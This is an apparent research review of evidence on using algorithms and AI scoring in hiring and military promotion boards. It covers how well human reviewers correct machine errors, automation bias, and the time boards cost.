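Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 managers overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. Managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

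The researchers did not randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test, so other differences between managers could have affected the result. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held, however, when the researchers looked only at pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy.

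They could also examine some of the false rejections, because managers sometimes passed over a green applicant and then hired the same person in a later month. These applicants stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that difference could be chance. The difference was clearer when reds had been hired first. Greens who had been passed over stayed 14 per cent longer than those reds, and yellows stayed 12 per cent longer.

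In six companies with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting somewhat shorter service to get more productive workers.

These findings come from jobs in which the median worker lasted 99 days. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A colonel on a promotion board is in a similar position, because most of the officers he selects will serve under somebody else. But Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private knowledge may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. They cite research in which human reviewers of scientific proposals provided useful information beyond CVs and other quantitative measures.

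### Estimating what happened to the people nobody chose

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) examined hiring for more skilled jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company. According to MIT Sloan, the data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés. The researchers asked whom an algorithm would have chosen to interview, and how many of them the company would have hired.

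They tried two algorithms. The first, an ordinary trained model, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second, which they call exploration, added a bonus for applicants whose chances were more uncertain. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20 per cent, but the company has interviewed 500 people with backgrounds like the first applicant's and only ten with backgrounds like the second's. The exploration algorithm picks the second applicant, whose real chance could be much higher, and uses the result to update its predictions.

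The company hired 10 per cent of the applicants its recruiters picked. It would have hired an estimated 32 per cent of the ordinary model's picks and 27 per cent of the exploring model's.

Most of the algorithms' picks never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated how they would have done by weighting the results of similar applicants who did. In an invented example, an algorithm picks 80 applicants with engineering degrees and 20 with history degrees. Recruiters had interviewed ten of each, and the company hired four of the engineers and one of the historians. At those rates, the company would hire 32 of the engineers and two of the historians the algorithm picked, a success rate of 34 per cent.

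This works only if the recruiters had no hidden reason for choosing the engineers they did. Li and colleagues think that is realistic, because the recruiters saw little more than the résumés the algorithm used and never met the applicants. To check, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners. If the strict screeners had real insight, the people they picked should have done better later on than the lenient screeners' picks, but they did no better.

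An armed force could use both methods, since promotion boards also work mainly from a file. The Air Force in effect switched from lenient to strict screening when it cut its promotion rate for staff sergeants after 2019. If the sergeants who barely qualified in 2019 did as well as those far above the line, the formula did little to separate good candidates from average ones. But weighting doesn't work for any kind of officer whom boards never select. The Indian Army, for example, could not have used weighting to learn how women would do in posts it had closed to them.

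The two algorithms also chose very different people. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of those the company interviewed. The ordinary model would have cut that share to 4.2 per cent, and the exploring model would have raised it to 24.3 per cent. An army that trains a model only on officers it has already promoted should expect a drop like the ordinary model's.

The main outcome in this study is whether the company hired someone, which was a human judgement. The algorithms were therefore better than the recruiters at predicting the decisions of the company's interviewers and the applicants' replies. Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotion records for some hires. The algorithms' scores seemed to correlate more closely with these than the scores of a model that copied the recruiters, but the group was small and had already passed selection.

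### Following everyone

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids some of this guesswork by following applicants whether or not they got the job. The researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States, and professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found about 80 per cent of them.

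Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers analyzed both scores together, the figures were 6.8 points for the AI and 0.9 for the recruiters, although the difference between them was borderline statistically significant. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer affected how they scored the rest. They also bunched their scores together, as the boards in Alaska did.

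Finding a job is still a weak measure of merit because it depends on what other employers think. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, and if some of the applicants' later employers also used it, the tool was partly predicting its own scores.

The employer also lost applicants by asking for a recorded interview. Only 40 per cent of those asked completed it, while 85 per cent of those who faced no interview stayed interested. Many of the best qualified dropped out. Better scoring is little help if the strongest candidates have left, though dropouts matter less to a service that considers its own officers for promotion.

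In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report an employment gain from using prediction to place refugees. Placement is easier to study than selection because everyone goes somewhere and researchers can see how each person does. Armed forces could test a program on job assignments in a similar trial before using it for promotions.

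### Letting a machine ask the questions

Kuncel and colleagues think that people are good at gathering information about candidates and less good at combining it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether a machine could also gather the information. They worked with a recruiting company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. The company randomly assigned these applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. In every case a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

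Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73 per cent got an offer, against 8.70 per cent of the others. They were also 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to stay a month. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel report no fall in the new hires' productivity. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*.

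The larger figures are partly because recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough. A board with 60 places can't select more than 60 people, however well the interviews go. The more relevant figure for a board is that, among applicants who had accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to be in the job after a month.

Another difference between the groups makes the result harder to interpret. Recruiters who reviewed a human interview had always conducted it themselves, whereas those who reviewed an AI interview came to it fresh. Some of the benefit may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which an employer could do without any AI. (After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruiting company.)

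People made all the decisions in the experiment, so it didn't test whether a rule chooses better than a board. It is more relevant to the interviews and tests in the Army's command assessment than to a promotion board, which doesn't interview candidates.

### How far two boards would agree

An officer's score depends partly on which board reads the file. Few published studies compare the scores two military boards give the same files, but the officer-training figures from Campion and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.82 between two three-member boards.

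At that level of agreement, two boards that each picked the top half of the list would share only about 81 per cent of their choices. If each picked the top tenth, the overlap would be a little under 60 per cent. The more selective the competition, the more an officer's result depends on which board they happen to get, and competition generally gets tighter at higher ranks.

The same figures can be used to estimate how much a rule can gain just by being consistent. Kuncel and colleagues suspect that inconsistency is the main reason experts do worse, and they recommend averaging several raters. If one rater's scores have a validity of 0.28, averaging a very large number of similar raters would raise it to about 0.36, halfway to the formula's 0.44. But if 0.28 is the validity of a three-member board, averaging any number of such boards would raise it to only 0.31. So to do much better than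 a board of independent readers, a rule has to weigh the facts better as well as more consistently.

### From call centres to battalion command

The finding about equal weights is the most likely to hold for senior officers. Once people have judged each part of a record, adding up their marks with equal weights tends to predict at least as well as their overall impression. An Air Force board could test this with little extra work by having members score leadership, job performance and the other "whole person" factors separately before giving their usual overall score.

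Two common objections to formulas are that the job keeps changing and that there are too few cases to fit weights. Kuncel and colleagues answer that moderate changes in the weights barely affect the predictions, and that experts can set new weights themselves when a job changes. This answer is reasonable for general qualities such as leadership, but less convincing when a service wants a skill that its old reports never recorded.

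The size of the gain may not carry over to military promotion. Assessors in these studies often combined tests, interviews and exercises, which measured different things. A promotion file consists largely of reports by superiors, and when nearly all of them are glowing, a formula or a board has little distinct information to combine. The gains in length of service at call centres carry over even less, because most officers who take command of a battalion will finish the tour, including some who command badly.

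Performance in command is also hard to measure without relying on the same kind of opinion. If boards undervalue officers who flew gunships, and the generals who later write those officers' reports do too, the boards' low scores will seem accurate, and so will those of a model that copies the boards. Promotion to the next rank is a flawed measure for the same reason, and officers whom a board picks early may also get the better jobs. Unit inspections and soldiers' ratings of their commander would help, although a commander's results depend partly on the unit he inherits. Even with a good measure, a service would need several hundred officers to tell a validity of 0.28 from one of 0.40.

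Armed forces have one advantage over the companies in these studies, because they often consider the same person again. A service could score everyone by a formula and keep the scores from the board and from later raters. It could then compare officers with high formula scores who were selected on a second look with lower-scoring officers whom the first board had preferred, much as Hoffman and colleagues did with their green and yellow applicants.

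That would still leave out everyone who is never selected. To learn about them, a service would have to promote some officers whom its board would normally reject. Doing so would carry the least risk in the gray zone around the cut line, where the board has already found the candidates hard to separate. If the board and the formula disagreed about two officers in that zone, the service could draw lots between them and track how the winner performs. Officers might well object to having their careers depend on a lottery, especially under "up or out".

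## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Even a program that predicts better than a board will misjudge some candidates, and the US services rely on human reviewers to correct those mistakes. But reviewers will also change some decisions that were correct, so review can add mistakes as well as remove them.

### When review does more good than harm

Suppose a program is wrong about a share *p* of the candidates. A reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability *h* and overturns a right one with probability *s*. If each mistake costs *C* and each review costs *r*, review pays when

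*C* × [*p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *s*] > *r*

The first product in the brackets is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects a mistake, and the second is the share in which the reviewer introduces one.

A reviewer who catches half of the program's mistakes and spoils one right decision in 20 has an *h* of 0.5 and an *s* of 0.05. If the program misjudges 30 per cent of candidates, this reviewer removes 15 mistakes in every 100 cases and adds 3.5. If the program misjudges 5 per cent, the same reviewer removes 2.5 mistakes and adds 4.75. The organisation would then be better off without review, even before counting the reviewer's pay.

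When review is free, it breaks even if the program's error rate is *s* / (*h* + *s*), which here is about 0.09. If a mistake costs as much as 100 reviews, the break-even rate rises to about 0.11. The break-even rate for free review depends only on the ratio of *h* to *s*, so it is the same for a timid reviewer who catches 10 per cent of mistakes and spoils 1 per cent of right decisions as for the bolder one. A reviewer who changes decisions at random has equal *h* and *s*, and helps only if the program is wrong more than half the time.

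Leaving aside its cost, review helps if more than half of the changes reviewers make are right. Meehl wanted experts to keep a similar count of their exceptions, and the hiring managers who overruled a job test would probably have fallen short of this standard.

No armed force can fill in the formula exactly, because none has a list of the majors it should have selected. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that *h* and *s* are the same for every file. It is still useful for comparing ways to organise a review.

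### Which files people should read

In an invented example, a program screens 2,000 records before a board sits. It passes 800 and rejects 1,200, but 60 of the passes and 40 of the rejections are wrong. Of these 100 mistakes, 80 are among the 400 records nearest the cutoff. The reviewers again catch half of the mistakes they see and overturn one in 20 of the correct decisions.

| Files that people review | Number of files | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Mistakes left |
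| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 2,000 | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| Rejections only | 1,200 | 20 | 58 | 138 |
| Nearest the cut line | 400 | 40 | 16 | 76 |
| A random sample | 400 | 10 | 19 | 109 |

Reviewing the files near the cut line is the only design that reduces the number of mistakes, because the program decides 20 per cent of those files wrongly. But candidates who are hard for a program to tell apart may be hard for people to tell apart too. If the reviewers corrected 40 per cent of the mistakes near the line and overturned 15 per cent of the right decisions there, 116 mistakes would remain instead of 76.

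The table makes the review of rejections look worse than it is. The 58 weak candidates whom reviewers wrongly restore still have to get past the board, so restoring each one does little harm beyond the time it takes to read a file. The 20 good candidates would otherwise have had no chance. If restoring a weak candidate does a tenth as much harm as losing a good one, reviewing rejections does more good than harm when more than 1 per cent of them are wrong. In this example, 3.3 per cent are. This argument applies to an early screen but not to a final decision, where every restored candidate takes somebody's place.

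Reviewing only the close calls also misses any mistakes the program makes with high confidence. If it misreads the way a whole branch writes its reports, it may rank good officers from that branch far below the cutoff, where reviewers won't see their files. A random sample of all files would include some of these officers.

Reviewing a sample of decisions is mainly a way to measure the program's error rate, and the result is easy to misread. In the example, reviewers would change 29 of the 400 decisions they sampled, including 19 that were right. A service that counted every change as a program error would put the program's error rate at 7 per cent when it was really 5 per cent. To check the changes, the service could have a second panel read the disputed files without knowing which decision came from the program. It could also test its reviewers by swapping the program's scores between a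 few very different officers and counting how many of the swaps the reviewers notice.

People can also score the files before they see the machine's score. That changes how well they review, whichever files they read.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, lowers *h*. Researchers can measure this bias by asking people for a judgement before and after showing them the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines the problem in pathology, describes a measure that counts the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

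The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, raises *s*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people closely followed a biased AI's recommendations. They recruited 528 people online and gave them sets of five CVs, with four minutes to choose three applicants from each set for interview. In each set, two applicants were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all with equally good CVs. The fifth lacked the qualifications. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control its bias.

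Participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate when the AI gave no recommendations or balanced ones. When it recommended only white applicants for well-paid jobs, 90 per cent of participants chose more white applicants than non-white ones, compared with 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white applicants. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices substantially.

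Since the four main applicants were equally good, following the AI didn't make any single choice worse. The harm was in the pattern across choices, and each participant saw a completely one-sided recommendation only once. A reviewer who checks one promotion file at a time is in much the same position. Someone has to count the results for the whole list to find this kind of bias.

Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Participants followed even the most one-sided recommendations 85 to 91 per cent of the time, which is worse than her comment suggests. The researchers also excluded 345 of the 2,300 choices because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant. Excluding inattentive choices is reasonable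 in an experiment, but an employer's inattentive reviewers still decide who gets an interview.

Professionals in a European Commission experiment did nearly the reverse. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Members of the public had earlier played the applicants. The "job" was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and the "loan" was money the applicants could choose whether to repay.

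Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. One group worked alone, another had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

The participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when a model's grades for two applicants were two points apart, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice, but they earned no more with its help than without it. If they went against the advice about 45 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, their *h* and *s*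 were equal, and they did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. When they used the fair model, this preference disappeared, and when they used the discriminatory one, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They benefited little from the model's accuracy but picked up some of its bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

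Gaudeul and colleagues also say that the professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. Their figures only partly support this, since the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with either model or with none. The discriminatory hiring model was also more accurate than the fair one, at 91 per cent against about 85, so people paid by results had some reason to follow it despite the warning.

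The experiment most like a selection board's work took place during a real admissions season at a selective American university. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications to score applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

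Where the two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 per cent of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 per cent of those whose officers saw the lower. The gap could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. But so few applicants were admitted that the data can't rule out a gap of about one percentage point, which would mean that showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

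The admissions officers had essays and letters of recommendation to read, and the model had never seen the letters. Wilson's online participants had a minute for each CV and no good reason to prefer one qualified applicant to another. People probably rely on a machine most when they have little other information. A promotion board has full records to read, but if it has to review hundreds in a few days, it may behave more like Wilson's participants than the officers. The experiment with the officers also doesn't show whether they caught the model's mistakes. They may have mostly ignored the model, even when it was right.

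### Checking a machine that is better than the reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

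Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of researchers who ran the same experiment on different tasks.

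| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time on both tasks. People raised its accuracy by 17 points on the bird task, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes. They lowered its accuracy by 4 points on the hotel-review task. If they corrected a fifth of its mistakes there, they must also have changed about 13 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

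This result weakens the case for having a board check a scoring rule. Formulas have usually predicted job performance better than experts have, so a board reviewing a good formula would be closer to the hotel-review case than to the bird case. It would probably choose better than a board working alone, but worse than the formula. However, the results varied a great deal between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers. An organisation may also have good reasons not to let a machine decide alone, in which case the relevant comparison is between a board with the formula and a board without it.

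In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) criticizes how governments regulate algorithms. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 stress that officials must have discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input. Nearly all the research he reviewed suggested that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them.

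Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its errors. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one. Green cites police in London who checked possible matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges instead trusted the algorithms too little. They often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score.

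His second objection is that the promise of human oversight makes people comfortable with algorithms that nobody should use. It can also shift the blame for a bad system onto the staff who operate it. He thinks officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they trust it only because someone will regularly override it. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that their form of human review works, and to get public approval before using it.

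Reviewers may also become worse at catching mistakes when the program is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but, with a higher-quality one, did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua called this effect "falling asleep at the wheel". If a program's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 5 but its reviewers catch 30 per cent of its mistakes instead of 50, missed mistakes fall only from 5 to 3.5 per 100 cases.

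People may also overlook the worst errors. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online prediction task with 292 participants. They were 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over an equally accurate person if they could adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and being able to make adjustments made the final decisions worse.

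### What has improved review

Staff in real jobs have sometimes done better than Green's argument predicts. Lee and colleagues describe research on child-welfare hotlines, where workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the score when the system displayed a wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward was 20 per cent under the algorithm alone, and workers reduced it to 9 per cent. These workers presumably had the caller's account to compare with the score, whereas many participants in laboratory experiments had nothing similar.

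The best-supported change to the process is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Half the participants saw its assessment before judging, and the other half saw it afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy more when they saw it before judging.

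Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. In one, people predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In the other, people choosing lower-carbohydrate substitutes for a dish coped better with wrong advice if they had already committed to an answer.

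Committing to a judgement before seeing the machine's advice can protect reviewers from bad advice, but it may also keep them from using good advice. In a third experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw the prediction of a program they knew to be right 68 per cent of the time. They seldom changed their minds.

A selection board could avoid that by treating the program's score as one more member's score. The members would score each file before seeing the program's score, and reread only the files on which their scores and the program's differed widely, as Air Force boards do with split scores. The drawback is that people would have to score every file. The special operations panel could do this for the 10 to 20 per cent of records that Newton and Masaitis would have its members score by hand, provided the members did not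 see the network's scores first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trial in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An employer should therefore expect few reversals if its software lets reviewers accept a rejection with one click but makes them write a memo to reverse it. The memo requirement could be an advantage if most reversals would be wrong, because it discourages bad changes as well as good ones. Requiring a short reason for either decision would at least remove this incentive to agree.

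The evidence for other remedies is weaker:

- **Explanations.** Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between systems that explained their advice or gave a confidence level and systems that didn't. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. The Army's staff may still find them useful for working out why AutoCSL misjudged a branch, which is a different job from checking one officer's file.
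- **Training.** According to Green, it reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious racial associations first. This seemed to make them about 13 per cent more likely to choose against the usual stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.
- **Time.** *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that research on time pressure has given conflicting results, which may depend on the task.
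- **Pay.** The professionals in the Commission's experiment earned more for choosing well, and it didn't teach them when to follow the model. They wanted to know whether their past choices had been right and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

Feedback is the hardest of these for a promotion board to get, because a member may have retired before anyone knows how a restored major did as a colonel.

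Military education might help reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets the same target-identification task that members of the public had done, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion than people of similar age and education. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove military training was the reason. The cadets were also volunteers and decades younger than the officers who sit on promotion boards.

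The most encouraging evidence from hiring comes from Kaya and Bogers, who studied 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a program offered the recruiter 100 CVs from the company's database. The recruiter could look at them or skip them, then search the database directly. The researchers compared the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted with the share of men, so a ratio of 1 meant equal treatment.

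| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
| --- | --- |
| Program's top choices, without review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the program's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – contacts found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Reviewing the program's list raised the ratio, but the ratio was highest among the people recruiters later found themselves. Recruiters who only checked the list would have missed these candidates. Similarly, a board that sees only the officers a program has passed can't restore those it rejected.

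Recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the figures don't prove that looking at the list made their later searches fairer. The ratio compares the candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired, so the ratio doesn't measure accuracy either.

### What "human in the loop" promises

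In one survey that Kyra Wilson cites, 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026; a different Wilson) argue in *Humanwashing* that organisations giving such assurances say too little about what the reviewer does. They use the term, which is similar to greenwashing, for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a human.

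*Humanwashing* argues that the phrase "human in the loop" suits a remotely operated machine, where sensors inform the operator, the operator sends a command, and the sensors pick up the result. Most systems that help with decisions about people have no such return path. A loop does exist when people's corrections help to train a model, and the Army has something like this when it retrains its algorithm after finding officers the algorithm missed. But the paper points out that a learning loop isn't designed to protect the person whose case is being decided now.

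The paper recommends asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. That is a good test, though the paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. It also overstates one piece of evidence, taking Vaccaro and colleagues' results to mean that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with it did worse than the AI alone but still much better than people alone.

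Job applicants find human involvement reassuring. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between descriptions of hiring processes. Having a person make the final decision raised a process's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points, a larger effect than that of a right of appeal, a chance to opt out or an audit for bias. An employer can therefore gain considerable trust by adding a reviewer, even if the reviewer corrects nothing.

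The rate at which reviewers overrule a program doesn't show whether they improve its decisions. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia overrule RisCanvi, a program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 per cent of the time. Only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may well be rubber-stamping its ratings, but overruling it more often would help only if most of the extra changes were right.

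An employer also has to specify what its reviewers are meant to prevent. In a worked example on hiring, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines the risk as a program rating applicants as less suitable than they are. Reviewers guarding against that risk should start with the rejected applicants.

The Army is better placed than most employers to find out whether its reviewers help. It could compare the assessment results of the dozen or so officers its leaders added to AutoCSL's list in 2023 with those of the lowest-ranked officers AutoCSL chose. A dozen officers are too few to settle the question, but several years of such additions might be enough.

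The Army could also run an experiment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone with people who see an AI's prediction and people who see both the prediction and the evidence for it. It also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of candidates than for others. The Army could randomly assign files from an old board to reviewers under each of these conditions and include a few deliberately wrong scores. Nobody's career would depend on the result.

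## How much work automation saves

Every file a person reviews takes up some of the time automation is supposed to save. The services publish little about how many hours their boards take, but the available figures suggest that reading files is only part of the work.

### What boards cost in senior people's time

The Army held 90 centralised boards a year at Fort Knox, according to *HRC addresses Board File preparation in Facebook outreach to field* (Ruderman, 2017). The boards decide on promotions, commands, schooling and separations, and some sit for weeks. The Kaiserslautern American, a newspaper for US forces in Germany, listed one year's boards for captains as meeting from 4 to 20 March, and those for majors from 22 April to 13 May.

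The table compares three boards. The Army's numbers come from Spain's *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process* (2020), except the number of members, which comes from The Military Leader's blog post *Making Sense of Battalion Command Selection*. The Navy's numbers come from Corbett, and the Air Force's come from Newton and Masaitis.

| Board | Members | Records | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
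| Army battalion command, before 2020 | 5 to 12 in each division | About 1,900 a year | About 90 seconds a file |
| Navy lieutenant commander, fiscal 2024 | 53 | 3,284 | No fixed limit per record |
| Air Force special operations command, 2020 | About 15 | 332 flying officers, plus special tactics officers | Several days |

Other officials give figures close to 90 seconds per file. In *Battalion Commanders Are the Seed Corn of the Army* (2019), McConville, then the Army's chief of staff, and McGee put the average at two minutes. At 90 seconds each, one member would need 47.5 hours to read all 1,900 files. If 12 members read every file, the total would be 570 hours, but the actual total was probably lower because the smaller divisions had fewer readers.

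On the Navy board, each member would have had about 62 records to read closely. The group vote probably takes far more time. If all 53 members vote together, every minute a record stays on the screen uses 53 minutes of their combined time. One minute for each of the 1,131 officers at the normal point for promotion would take almost 1,000 hours. A first reading of the same records, at 20 minutes each, would take 377 hours. Software that summarises records for the first reader won't reduce the time spent on the group vote unless it also shortens the briefings.

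The most precise official figure is for a special selection board, which reconsiders an officer whom an earlier board missed or misjudged. Air Force Reserve Command says that each special board takes 200 to 280 hours of senior leaders' time, or 40 hours for each of its five or seven members, and can cost nearly $30,000.

### Eight weeks and 18 hours

DefenseScoop reported that AutoCSL, the Army's command algorithm, took less than 18 hours to do a job that typically takes people up to eight weeks. That time included the overnight run, the branches' checks the next morning, and delivering an approved list to the general by about 2 p.m. It didn't include the roughly two years Saling's team had spent building and testing this and other algorithms.

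Both figures measure elapsed time, not hours worked. If the figure of 90 seconds per file is right, a member could read every file in about six working days, so preparation, travel and paperwork, or holding several boards one after another, must have taken up most of the eight weeks.

The Army also kept a board to read files. It moved the old command board from the start of the process to the end and renamed it the Job Performance Panel (Pilgrim, 2023, *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections*). The panel read the files of officers whom the assessment had certified for command, along with a card describing each officer's performance in the assessment (Vestal, 2023, *CAP25 closes with largest assessment of candidates to date*).

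The algorithm reduced the number of files that board members had to read. In 2020, the first full year of the assessment, 750 of the roughly 1,900 eligible officers attended it. If the panel had about 750 files to read in 2023, its reading fell by about 60 per cent. With 12 readers for every file, that would save 345 hours, which is useful but much less than a fall from eight weeks to 18 hours suggests.

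Staff also had extra checks to do. Col. Bob O'Brien, who ran the assessment, told Pilgrim that staff found one officer whose file the algorithm should have processed but hadn't. Officers the algorithm had not selected could still attend if a three-star general endorsed them, and 18 did. O'Brien took the small number as a sign that the algorithm was accurate. But few lieutenant colonels can easily ask a three-star general for a favour, so some good officers may not have tried.

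### Whether tired boards choose worse

Shorter boards might also choose better, if members make worse decisions when they are tired. Corbett considers this a serious risk in the Navy, although the direct evidence is thin, and nobody has shown that members choose worse officers late in the day. Researchers who informally observed boards for fiscal 2022 thought that members might have too much information to process. A separate survey, answered by 54 senior officers and 60 senior enlisted personnel, suggested that members wanted regular breaks and would prefer more than one reader for each record. Corbett planned interviews with at least ten officers to learn more, but left them for a later researcher.

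The rest of the argument comes from general psychology. A study of 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges found that they became less likely to rule for the prisoner as a session went on and more likely again after a meal break. A study of 800,000 employees found that fewer joined a pension plan when it offered more funds to choose from.

Corbett warns against generalising from these studies because promotion boards weigh more factors than parole judges do. Corbett also notes that researchers have failed to reproduce some prominent psychology findings. The parole results would look the same if weaker cases tended to come up late in each session. Choosing among 30 pension funds is also quite different from voting on one record at a time.

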